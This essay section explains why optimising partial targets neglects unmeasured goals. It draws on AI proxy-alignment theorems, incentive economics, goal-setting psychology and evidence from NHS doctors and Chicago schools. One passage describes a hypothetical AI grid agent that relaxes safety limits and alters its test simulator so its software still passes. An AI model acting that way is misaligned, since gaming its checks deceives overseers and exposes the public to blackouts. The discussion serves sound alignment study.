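They also require less precise judgements of value. Compactness still holds if we change the zero point or the unit of overall value, but not if we apply the squeezing in the third row. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can have gaps as long as it compares the start with the outcomes where the neglected goal is at its lower bound. Minimal Balance requires only that we know which outcomes are best. This partly answers the reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell who doubted that a single number could represent human preferences.

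Actual Balance is very close to the conclusion. Once we accept that things would be worse than now if a certain goal were at its minimum, and that pursuing the target will push it there, the conclusion follows. But the condition still gives a department a useful question, which is whether any number of papers could make up for research of no significance at all. Neth thinks not, and few academics would disagree. If the only neglected goal were the health of the office plants, enough papers could make up for it.

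One such goal is enough. The department has to think of it but doesn't have to be able to measure it. Neth's case for the condition is strongest where things are already going fairly well, because he appeals to the idea that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That idea is less convincing in a department that is failing at everything.

### When the target leaves nothing out

An obvious response is to make the target more complete. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study how good a proxy must be before it is safe to optimise without limit. In their model, researchers can check that an AI agent's values resemble human values in some specified way, then let the agent act.

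They define an *optimiser* as a rule for shifting probability towards outcomes that score well on a target. With no optimising power, the rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. More power never lowers the average score. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to outcomes that score close to the maximum, and the average score approaches that maximum.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if optimising it eventually takes the average human value to η or below and keeps it there. This must happen for every optimiser that fits the definition, not just most, and for all starting probabilities. A proxy is *catastrophic* if the average approaches the lowest possible value.

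In a railway example, two trains approach a junction, and an agent sets two switches. People value the four settings at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one makes an unnecessary turn, and 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's values are the same except that it values the crash at 1.

One kind of optimiser multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is the optimiser's power, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the agent's mistake has the following effect.

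| Optimising power, k | Probability of a crash | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

Two theorems describe how strict the researchers' check must be when the number of outcomes is finite. Suppose the researchers can guarantee that the agent disagrees with people about at most a certain share of the outcomes. If people regard no outcome as perfect and don't value all outcomes equally, a catastrophic proxy can pass any check that allows even one disagreement. The proof constructs such a proxy by giving the worst outcome a perfect score, as the railway agent did. With four settings, the check would have to exclude a disagreement rate of 25 per cent. With twenty switches, there are about a million settings, and the check would have to exclude one disagreement in a million.

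The second theorem is more encouraging. If people regard some outcomes as perfect, and value the outcomes at three or more different levels, then a catastrophic proxy must disagree with people's values about every perfect outcome and at least one other. If a quarter of the million settings were perfect, a check that kept disagreement to 25 per cent or less would exclude all catastrophic proxies. But an agent's proxy could still give one crash a perfect score. The crash would then tie with the truly perfect settings, so an optimiser might choose it. Cross and colleagues don't count such a proxy as catastrophic, because some optimisers would avoid the crash, but few railways would accept the risk.

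The railway agent's error concerns one particular outcome. Cross and colleagues also consider agents with a mis-weighted proxy, which includes all the right goals but weighs them wrongly. If the feasible set is bounded, some mis-weighted proxy is η-catastrophic exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still produce as many meals as possible, with no satisfaction, if that point is on the frontier.

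The theorem allows any proxy that is continuous and rises with every goal, not only weighted sums. A suitably curved proxy can select any point on the frontier, including points where the frontier curves inward, which no weighted sum can select.

In Neth's first example, the worst points on the frontier are the two corners, each worth 4.25. A target that omits y leads to one of them. A target that includes both goals but weights them badly enough can lead to an equally bad result, but not a worse one, because any target that rises with both goals leads to the frontier. So unless the weights are restricted, including both goals guarantees no better a result here than including only one.

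Such a proxy would reach the worst feasible outcome only in unusual cases. Normally the worst outcome has every goal at its lower bound, and an agent that cared about any of them would move away from it. A fully catastrophic proxy is possible only if there is a feasible outcome where every other feasible outcome is better on at least one goal and worse on at least one other. Cross and colleagues draw a slanted diamond with two such points but concede that it isn't a natural shape.

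### What "there exists" shows about likelihood

Cross and colleagues prove that bad proxies exist, but they are clear that this doesn't make them likely. Still, if even one catastrophic proxy can pass a check, passing it doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe. To learn how often a bad proxy would occur, we also need to know how the agent came to have its values.

In Neth's example, maximising a weighted sum leads to the corner only if x has at least 19 times the weight of y. If x has twice the weight of y, it leads to (3.74, 2.74), which is worth 6.47 out of a possible 6.64. A restaurant owner whose weights are wrong by a factor of two would probably be fine on a frontier of this shape.

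In the railway example, suppose the agent scores one of the four settings wrongly, each setting is equally likely to be the wrong one, and the wrong score is a random number between 0 and 1. With unlimited optimising power, the agent chooses the best setting 75 per cent of the time and crashes the trains 2.5 per cent of the time. Now suppose there are twenty switches, which give about a million settings. Half of the settings cause a crash, and the agent gives random scores to a random 1 per cent of all settings. People still value the best settings at 0.9, but around a thousand of the mistaken scores will be higher than that. The agent will therefore almost certainly choose a setting it has scored wrongly, with about an even chance of a crash. This makes a crash about twenty times as likely as in the first case, even though the agent is right about 99 per cent of settings rather than 75 per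 cent.

An agent's real mistakes may be concentrated in situations unlike any it has met, rather than scattered at random. An agent that has learned to avoid collisions at one junction, for example, will probably avoid them at others. Cross and colleagues point out that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions, which is a reason to treat simpler proxies as more likely. But simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function, and by choosing the language, one can make the probability of any given proxy as high or low as one likes. They also prove that in continuous worlds, a catastrophic proxy exists however strict the check, as long as the check allows some disagreement. The proof adds a thin spike at the worst outcome, and they admit that the resulting proxy is not particularly natural.

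Marklund and colleagues go further and ask what happens on average. They start with two robots that act without any knowledge of what we want. An untrained robot that moves at random will fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary objective might change the world beyond recognition. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

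Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, and whose objective depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading is too high. The agent therefore relaxes the safety limits, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. It has improved everything in its objective by giving up protection against a major blackout. Its designers could correct this failure once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

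Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about human values that the designer must convey for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold on average. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The second factor arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so must supply a long list of safe alternatives.

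The size of the minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and fully optimising an arbitrary objective is worth 0.001, including an allowance for chance variation. The first factor is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must convey at least 4 million bits, which is only half a megabyte. For their software agents, however, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. These figures are illustrative, and they assume that safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

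The theorem also assumes that the designer can infer nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that this helps little, because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable together or not at all, so the designer still needs a long list of groups. Their argument is less plausible for broad groups. At almost any railway junction, there is some way to avoid a collision, and a designer who could convey the value of avoiding one wouldn't need a separate entry for every setting of the switches.

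## Why people neglect what is not rewarded

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems, the optimiser neglects a goal because it makes no difference to the score. Most people aren't like that. A lecturer whose university counts only papers usually still wants her students to learn, and may spend evenings helping them without reward. Yet if the university starts paying for papers, her teaching will probably get worse.

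According to economists, an academic who earns bonuses for papers neglects her teaching because she could spend that time earning more bonuses. Psychologists suggest instead that concentrating on papers makes her less likely to notice that her teaching needs work. She may therefore neglect it without realising, whereas the economic explanation assumes she knows what she is giving up.

### A bonus on one of two tasks

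The standard economic model of incentive pay used to assume that the worker had a single task. In that model, a larger bonus makes her work harder, and the main drawback is that her income depends more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that this makes it puzzling that so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage. In their model, the worker has several tasks, so a bonus also affects how she divides her attention among them.

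Suppose a lecturer puts effort p into papers and t into teaching. Each unit of either gives her satisfaction worth 1. The department can count papers but can't measure teaching, so it adds a bonus of b for each unit of p. The strain of her effort reduces her satisfaction by ½p² + ½t² + ½pt. The last term makes the two tasks substitutes, since the more she does of one, the more strain each extra unit of the other adds.

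She increases each kind of effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

- for papers, p + ½t = 1 + b
- for teaching, t + ½p = 1

Rearranging the teaching equation gives t = 1 − ½p, so each extra unit of effort on papers takes half a unit away from teaching. Solving the two equations together gives p = 2/3 + 4b/3 and t = 2/3 − 2b/3. The last column of the table is the geometric mean, √(p × t), which suits a department that needs some of both.

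| Bonus | Papers | Teaching | Sum | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The lecturer likes teaching as much in the last row as in the first, but she no longer does any. Whether this is a loss depends on how the goals combine. A department that adds up papers and teaching would see every increase in the bonus as an improvement. For a department that needs both, a bonus of 0.25 does some good, because she does more work in total and the damage to teaching is still small. With a bonus of 0.5, the department is no better or worse off than with no bonus, and with a bonus of 1 it gets no value from her work because she does no teaching.

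These figures leave out the lecturer's extra effort. If we count her satisfaction and effort along with the department's value, the best bonus is 0.5 for the sum and only about 0.12 for the geometric mean.

A bonus can also increase the work she puts into the unpaid task. Suppose she teaches the subject she writes about, so that each task makes the other easier. The tasks are now complements, and the last term of her costs becomes −½pt. Without a bonus she puts 2 units into each. A bonus of 0.5 on papers raises papers to 2.67 and teaching to 2.33, although nobody pays her for teaching. If the tasks don't affect each other, teaching stays at 1 whatever the bonus.

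### When the best bonus is zero

Holmstrom and Milgrom give a formula for the best bonus when nobody can measure the other task at all:

b = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the department of one more unit of papers and of teaching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the lecturer does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much doing more of one task makes the other more tiring. r measures how much the lecturer dislikes risk, and σ² measures how much the paper count varies by luck.

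The numerator is the value of one more unit of papers minus the value of the teaching it displaces. In the example, each unit of papers displaces half a unit of teaching, so C₁₂/C₂₂ is ½. If the department values both tasks at 1 per unit and luck doesn't affect the paper count, the best bonus is 1 − ½ = 0.5. The denominator reduces the bonus when luck affects the count and the lecturer dislikes risk. With rσ² = 1, for instance, the best bonus drops to 0.29.

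If teaching is worth 2.5 per unit, the formula gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, so the department should charge her for writing papers, even though it wants papers and can count them perfectly. A charge wouldn't work if she could avoid it by keeping finished papers to herself. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when workers can lower their measured performance with no loss to themselves, the best bonus may be zero.

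They get a more extreme result for a builder renovating someone's house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to her without at least some of these. The builder cares only about his total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes for him. He is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee, and the homeowner can ask him to divide it as she prefers. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed. If she penalises speed, he puts none into it and does less work overall. A fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

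A real builder would not become rude to earn an extra penny. The sudden jump comes from assuming that he is completely indifferent between the tasks, and in the lecturer's case the decline is gradual. Still, the result offers an explanation for why home renovation contracts rarely reward punctuality, which had puzzled economists because delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner. Contracts for commercial buildings often do reward it. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so a bonus for speed is less likely to harm it. They admit that the reason may instead be that homeowners change their minds about the design too often for any deadline to hold.

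They conclude that nobody can work out the right incentive for a task by studying that task alone. For example, how strongly a department should reward a lecturer for papers depends on how well it can measure everything else that competes for the lecturer's time.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

The same reasoning suggests that an employer can also protect an unmeasured task by changing who owns the results. Fast-food chains run some restaurants themselves and license others to franchisees. In the research that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales. Managers of the company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A manager on commission might let the building and the restaurant's reputation deteriorate to increase this month's sales. A franchisee has less reason to do so, since she owns the business and would bear the loss.

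Electronics firms show a similar pattern. Anderson and Schmittlein found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom can explain this in two ways. Employed staff on weak commissions have less reason to neglect customers' goodwill, and an employer can forbid its staff to sell other companies' products. The evidence fits both explanations and can't show which is right, but it counts against the single-task view, in which only the measured task matters.

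Forbidding a competing activity works by removing the temptation, so it is most useful where bonuses are weak. Suppose a salesperson divides a fixed number of hours a week between work and private errands. An hour of her work is worth 10 to her firm, and t hours of errands are worth 16t − t² to her. With a commission of 6 an hour, she runs errands for 5 hours, after which another hour of them would be worth less to her than the commission. Those errands are worth 55 to her and the firm loses 50, so it makes sense to allow them. With a commission of 2, she spends 7 hours on errands, which are worth 63 to her, and the firm loses 70, so it should ban them. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that rigid bureaucratic rules may be a reasonable response to the difficulty of measuring what officials achieve.

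An employer can also regroup the tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer that divides many small tasks between two identical workers should never make both responsible for the same task. Anyone whose pay depends on a task bears some of the risk of bad luck in it, and sharing the task would expose two people to that risk. The employer should also give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. It can then pay the first worker strong bonuses without drawing effort away from the hard-to-measure tasks. The second worker should have weaker bonuses and a lighter workload. For example, a school might have different teachers for basic skills and higher-level thinking, and reward only the basic-skills teachers for test results.

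This gives a reason, besides those in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation, for dividing goals among people. But Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks. A factory can't make one worker responsible for the quantity of a product and another for its quality. This part of their analysis also leaves out complements and any benefit of variety. In the lecturer example, separating the tasks lowers output, because a lecturer tires faster if she does only one. Two lecturers who each do both tasks without a bonus produce a total of 1.33 units of papers and 1.33 of teaching. If one writes papers and the other teaches, they produce 1 unit of each.

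### What people overlook while aiming at a target

*Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) describes a 1990 study in which Staw and Boettger asked students to proofread a paragraph that was supposedly going into a brochure for their business college. The paragraph contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Some students were told to correct the grammar, others to correct the content, and others simply to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error than those given a specific goal.

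The specific goals may have narrowed the students' attention so much that they didn't see the other errors. But people also infer from a goal what somebody wants from them, so a student told to correct the grammar could have noticed a false claim about the college and left it alone, thinking the content was someone else's job. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the students afterwards which errors they had noticed. The difference matters to a manager because a reminder might help people who overlooked a problem, but it won't do much for people who saw it and decided it wasn't theirs.

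Narrow attention can make people overlook something even when they have nothing to gain by ignoring it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted the passes made by the team in white. Many failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the screen, beat their chest and left. But the viewers had no goal that involved the gorilla, whereas a lecturer who neglects her teaching has usually known for years that it is part of her job, so she is forgetting a goal she already has.

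*Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002) reports six studies of this kind of forgetting. When people had in mind a goal they were committed to, their other goals came to mind less easily. The researchers call this *goal shielding*. Its strength varied with people's commitment to the goal, their anxiety and depression, their general tenacity and their need for closure (the wish to have a question settled). Shielding can be useful, since a lecturer who kept thinking about her inbox would struggle to finish a paper, but it may also make her miss things she ought to notice.

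Shielding was stronger against other goals that served the same overarching purpose as the main one. This is a problem for anyone who sets a partial target, because the goals it leaves out are often of this kind. Papers and teaching both serve the purposes of a university, and walking and swimming both serve someone's health. A person committed to a daily step count might therefore find it harder to think of swimming than of something unrelated, like calling a friend. Shielding was weaker when the other goal helped with the main one. In the earlier example, where healthy staff produced papers more easily, a head of department who cared only about papers would still have some reason to keep staff health in mind.

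These results concern what comes to mind, and they don't show that a lecturer will neglect her students for a whole term. Psychologists also disagree about the cause. The usual theories explain the suppression of other goals by how people distribute limited mental resources, but McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues (2008) propose an explanation based on memory in *Inhibition in goal systems*. When people practise recalling some items from a group, the others become harder to recall. If this is right, a head of department who talks about the publication count at every meeting could make teaching harder to think of, even for staff who aren't especially committed to publishing.

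The stage people have reached with a goal may matter too. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) compared people in a deliberative mindset, in which people weigh up what to do, with people in an implemental mindset, in which they concentrate on how to do it. Both groups worked on a computer task while unrelated words appeared at random, and the deliberative group recognised more of the words in a later memory test. So people may take in more of their surroundings before they commit to a target than afterwards, though recognising stray words is simpler than noticing a neglected goal. A department that wants to know what its target leaves out should probably ask while it is still choosing the target.

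### The dispute over goal setting

These experiments are a small part of a large literature. For decades, the management researchers Edwin Locke and Gary Latham argued that specific, difficult goals raise performance more than telling people to do their best, and hundreds of experiments supported them. In a 2006 review, they claimed that performance rises in a straight line with the difficulty of the goal if people are committed to it, can reach it and have no conflicting goals.

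Ordóñez and colleagues accepted that goals motivate people but argued that researchers had largely ignored the harm. They compared goal setting to a prescription drug and wrote a warning label for it. Besides narrow focus, the side effects they list include cheating, excessive risk-taking and loss of interest in the work itself. In one of their examples, Ford set out in the late 1960s to build a car, the Pinto, that would weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under 2,000 dollars and be on sale in 1970. To meet the deadline, managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the car could catch fire in a collision.

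Locke and Latham published an angry reply the same year. CBS News quotes their advice that the critics should "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". The critics answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009). According to that paper, Locke and Latham mainly complained that the case against goals rested on anecdotes and only a few controlled studies. When the critics cited an experiment in which goals led to cheating, Locke and Latham replied "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also claimed to have been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals.

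In their answer, Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that anecdotes can't prove causes but said they can show where to look. They gave the example of Vioxx, an arthritis drug that had passed its clinical trials before reports of heart attacks emerged. They also cited experiments on three kinds of harm: risk-taking, cheating and narrow focus. The experiment on narrow focus was Staw and Boettger's. Latham and Locke then wrote a second reply, *Science and Ethics: What Should Count as Evidence Against the Use of Goal Setting?* (Latham and Locke, 2009).

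The two sides were partly talking about different things. Locke and Latham's claim is about performance on the task with the goal, among people without conflicting goals. In the lecturer's example, effort on papers also rises in a straight line with the bonus, from 0.67 to 2. An experimenter who recorded only papers would report a complete success, and the finding would be correct. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, most of the research used tasks with one clear measure, such as the number of anagrams solved, the electricity used or the number of sales. Such experiments can't show what happened to goals that nobody recorded, however many are run.

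That weakens the defence of goal setting, but it doesn't show that neglect is common or serious. "Is this a typical finding?" is a fair question about neglect as well as cheating, and the business cases can't answer it because the critics chose them for having gone wrong. The cases also mix neglect with other problems. In Ordóñez and colleagues' account of the Pinto, Ford's executives later discovered the danger but left the design alone because they calculated that lawsuits would cost less than repairs. By then they were knowingly accepting the danger rather than overlooking it. Mechanics at the retailer Sears, who faced a sales quota of 147 dollars an hour, charged customers for unnecessary repairs, which is closer to fraud than to neglect.

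The warning label advises managers to include every critical component in their goals, such as both quantity and quality, but one of the critics' own examples suggests that this may not be enough. Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave people a stock-selection task with one goal for quantity and another for quality. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to reach the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour goals that are easier to achieve and to measure. The same problem arises in field studies of targets in hospitals, schools and firms, because organisations rarely leave quality out of their goals altogether.

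### When people stop caring about the rest

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes cases in which people no longer care about the goal they neglect, unlike in the cases above. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of a relative of his who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything competing with it, such as friendship, which no device measured.

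Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens to people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer them a simplified version of those values, often a number, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life even though they haven't adapted it to suit themselves. It can also happen to groups. A philosophy department may agree that it cares most about students' curiosity and still base its everyday decisions on student evaluation scores.

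Someone can use a simple measure without value capture. She may count steps because "feeling well" is hard to aim at on a busy day. If after a few months she asks whether walking more has made her feel better, and stops counting if it hasn't, she is still using the count to serve her own goal. But Nguyen has heard many people say that they bought a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about both.

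Nguyen's main example shows how this differs from responding to a bonus. It comes from research by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder on the law school rankings of the magazine *US News and World Report*. Before the rankings, American law schools had different missions, such as academic research or helping poor communities nearby. The rankings depend mostly on the grades and test scores of new students and the employment of graduates. Schools that pursued other missions fell in the rankings and lost applicants and donations, so most gave up those missions. Their administrators may have regretted this, as the lecturer regrets neglecting her teaching. But Nguyen argues that many students stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and assumed that they should go to the highest-ranked school that would take them.

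It is hard to be sure what the students valued, because employers also look at rankings. An ambitious student might choose by rank while caring about other things, and Nguyen accepts that some did. His example of the Human Development Index, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life, partly avoids this difficulty. The index's committee warned clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments became intensely interested in their rank anyway, though no concrete rewards depended on it. Prestige could still have been an incentive.

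Value capture is therefore a problem for Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, a fixed wage, which protects teaching only because the lecturer wants to teach. Suppose there is no bonus, but years of watching her publication count have reduced her satisfaction from teaching from 1 to 0.75 per unit. She now puts 0.83 into papers and 0.33 into teaching, and the geometric mean is 0.53, lower than with a bonus of 0.5. If her satisfaction falls to 0.5, she stops teaching altogether, though she would still get some satisfaction from it. The department has no bonus to abolish, so it can't correct the problem that way. Ordóñez and colleagues cite evidence that rewards and goals can themselves reduce people's interest in a task for its own sake, so the harm from a bonus might continue even after the department withdrew it.

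If people no longer care about what they have given up, it is less clear that they have lost anything. The lecturer's students have certainly lost something, but a person who would rather count steps than hear an opera seems to be harming nobody, and she may have bought the Fitbit so that it would motivate her. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives people something standard instead of something that fits them. Institutions need measures that they can count reliably and compare across thousands of people, and such measures are unlikely to suit any one person very well.

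He supports this with an argument from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that we learn what to value by adopting goals for a while and noticing whether they bore or delight us. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of moving up the difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he looked instead for elegant climbs to do with as much control as possible. Someone who keeps the standard goal even when it injures her or makes her unhappy never makes this kind of adjustment. The argument assumes that people usually improve their values when they adjust them, which won't always be true. A person who finds exercise dull might change her goals and stop exercising, when she would have done better to keep following the step count.

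Reflecting on one's values may not protect against value capture, because one form of it, which Nguyen calls *application capture*, can spoil the reflection too. An academic may sincerely say throughout her career that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge whether her papers have contributed to understanding by how often other people cite them. She then writes more papers like the highly cited ones. Asking herself what she cares about won't reveal the problem, because her description of her values hasn't changed. If she asks whether her work lives up to those values, she will check the citations again.

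## What targets did to untargeted work in hospitals, schools and firms

If a university starts paying for papers, economists and psychologists both have reasons to expect its teaching to suffer, but they can't predict from theory by how much. To measure the effect, researchers need a record of the untargeted work and an estimate of how it would have gone without the target. Organisations tend to keep poor records of work that nobody is judging, but a few studies of doctors, schools and ambulance services have both the record and the estimate. The untargeted work got worse in some of these studies and improved in others.

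### Paying family doctors for part of their work

In April 2004, the UK's National Health Service began paying family doctors to meet quality targets. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, made up to a quarter of their income depend on 146 indicators, such as how many patients with a chronic condition had a recent blood pressure reading. Its designers made the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on too few things, but it still left out a lot of ordinary medical care.

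*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, by Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, followed 23 paid and 19 unpaid activities in 148 English practices with 653,500 sampled patients. It projected each activity's trend over the three years to 2002–3 forward to 2006–7 and compared the projection with what the practices did. In the first year of payment, 22 of the 23 paid activities were above trend, and unpaid care as a whole was on trend. By the third year, unpaid care had fallen below trend. Measurement tasks, such as checking cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure, were 5.6 per cent below trend as a group, and seven of the nine were individually below it. Unpaid prescribing was also below trend overall, though it varied a lot between activities.

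Care that the scheme didn't pay for was still better in 2007 than in 2001. The loss is the further improvement doctors would have made if the earlier trend had continued, so the result depends on whether it would have. The scheme started everywhere at once, so there were no practices outside it to compare. Doran and colleagues tested their method by using the first two years of data to predict 2002–3, and the predictions were close. But they tested it only one year ahead, and the main result assumes the trend would have continued for four.

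The trend may also have been too optimistic. Six of the 23 paid activities were below their own trends by the third year, and it is hard to see why payment would slow their improvement. Perhaps improvement was slowing everywhere as practices ran out of easy gains. However, the unpaid measurement tasks had the lowest scores of any group before the scheme began, so they had the most room to improve.

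*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. The table gives the median difference from trend, in percentage points. "Simple tasks" are those a doctor can do in any consultation.

| Care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| All indicators, payment introduced | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| All indicators, never paid | 0.0 | −1.9 |
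| All indicators, payment withdrawn | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Simple tasks, payment introduced | +5.8 | +0.6 |
| Simple tasks, never paid | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Simple tasks, payment withdrawn | −16.0 | −18.0 |

The figures for care that doctors were never paid extra to provide come from the same 19 activities that Doran and colleagues studied, so they don't independently confirm the earlier result. But they allow a better comparison, because a general slowdown should affect paid and unpaid care alike. After three years, unpaid simple tasks were 4.9 points further below trend than paid ones. This suggests that payment drew some effort away from unpaid tasks, unless doctors already considered those tasks less important and would have neglected them anyway.

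At the median, practices had gained 6.1 points on paid care after one year and lost nothing on unpaid care. After three years, they had gained 0.7 points on paid care and lost 1.9 on unpaid care. If a practice does equal amounts of both, the loss after three years outweighs the gain unless a point of unpaid care is worth less than 37 per cent of a point of paid care. This comparison is crude because the two medians cover different activities, but it shows how misleading an evaluation after one year could be.

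Other outcomes were mixed. By the third year, for the conditions in the scheme, hospital admissions that good primary care can prevent had fallen by 7.7 per cent relative to unrelated admissions, though other policies may have contributed. Deaths related to the scheme's targets fell no faster than in comparable countries. Patients reported slightly worse continuity of care, and many practice staff told interviewers they were paying less attention to patients' own concerns.

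The rows for withdrawn payment show what happened when a targeted goal became untargeted. The health service dropped many indicators in 2014, and Scotland abandoned the scheme in 2016. Where Ho and colleagues could compare similar indicators, introducing payment had raised them by 1.4 points after three years, and withdrawing it lowered them by 3.9. They find the withdrawal results easier to interpret because recorded quality was steady beforehand, so there is no need to guess how long an upward trend would have lasted. One possible explanation they offer for the fall is that payment had weakened doctors' own motivation, which would fit the evidence that rewards can reduce people's interest in a task. Doctors may also have kept doing some of the work but stopped recording it.

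### Untested subjects in Chicago

In 1996, Chicago began judging its schools by a reading test. A school where fewer than 15 per cent of pupils reached the national norm went on probation, and its staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in the third, sixth and eighth grades also had to pass tests in reading and maths to move up a grade. Pupils took science and social studies tests too, but nothing depended on the results.

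In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2002), the economist Brian Jacob compared pupils' scores before and after the change. The table uses his estimates for the fourth and eighth grades. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores vary. The last column adds up his separate estimates for pupils in the bottom tenth and for schools with the weakest results.

| Subject | Did the score count? | Average gain | Gain for the weakest pupils in the weakest schools |
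|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Yes | 0.234 | 0.259 |
| Reading | Yes | 0.172 | 0.195 |
| Science | No | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Social studies | No | 0.050 | 0.005 |

On average the neglected subjects improved, but by much less than the others. The weakest pupils made large gains in maths and reading and almost none in science and social studies. Jacob concludes that schools were moving resources between subjects, especially for low-achieving pupils. For each grade, he compares only one group of pupils from before the policy with one from after it, and he doesn't subtract any earlier trend, so science might have improved faster without the policy, or not at all.

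Some of the neglect seems to have happened within maths. Pupils improved by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic skills, such as arithmetic, and by 1.7 points on questions that required estimation, interpreting data or solving word problems. The arithmetic questions made up a large part of Chicago's test. Scores on a separate state exam, which placed more weight on problem-solving, didn't jump when the policy began. They kept rising roughly in line with their earlier trend, so pupils may not have lost any of the broader skills.

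In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every kind of question, but about twice as much on questions at the end of the test as on those at the beginning. Jacob takes this as a sign that they were trying harder on the day of the test.

### Pupils too far from the pass mark

A target can also leave out some people. The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law signed in January 2002, judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007) argue in *Left Behind by Design* that this gives a school little reason to help a pupil who is almost certain to pass or almost certain to fail. In their model, a pupil's score is the sum of her ability, any extra instruction and luck, and the school's penalty depends on how many pupils fail.

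Suppose luck has a standard deviation of 5 points, and extra lessons add 5 points to anyone's score. The table shows how much the lessons raise each pupil's chance of passing.

| Expected score without extra lessons | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 points | almost nothing |
| 58 | 38 points | 7 points |
| 75 | 0.1 points | 14 points |

All three pupils learn the same amount from the lessons, but with a pass mark of 60, the lessons substantially improve the school's result only when they go to the middle pupil. Raising the mark to 70 gives the school a reason to teach the strongest pupil instead. Neal and Schanzenbach point out that officials who set a higher standard to help struggling pupils may therefore increase the number that schools give up on.

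They tested this on Chicago's fifth-graders. They used the scores of pupils who took the state test in 2001, when little depended on it, to estimate the fifth-grade score to expect from a given third-grade score. They then compared these predictions with results in 2002, when the test counted, for ten groups of roughly 2,000 pupils each. Pupils near the middle gained most. The sixth group from the bottom scored over 0.13 standard deviations above expectations in maths and almost 0.1 in reading. The bottom two groups, who had less than a 10 per cent chance of reaching the standard, gained nothing, and the lowest group scored 0.04 standard deviations below expectations in maths.

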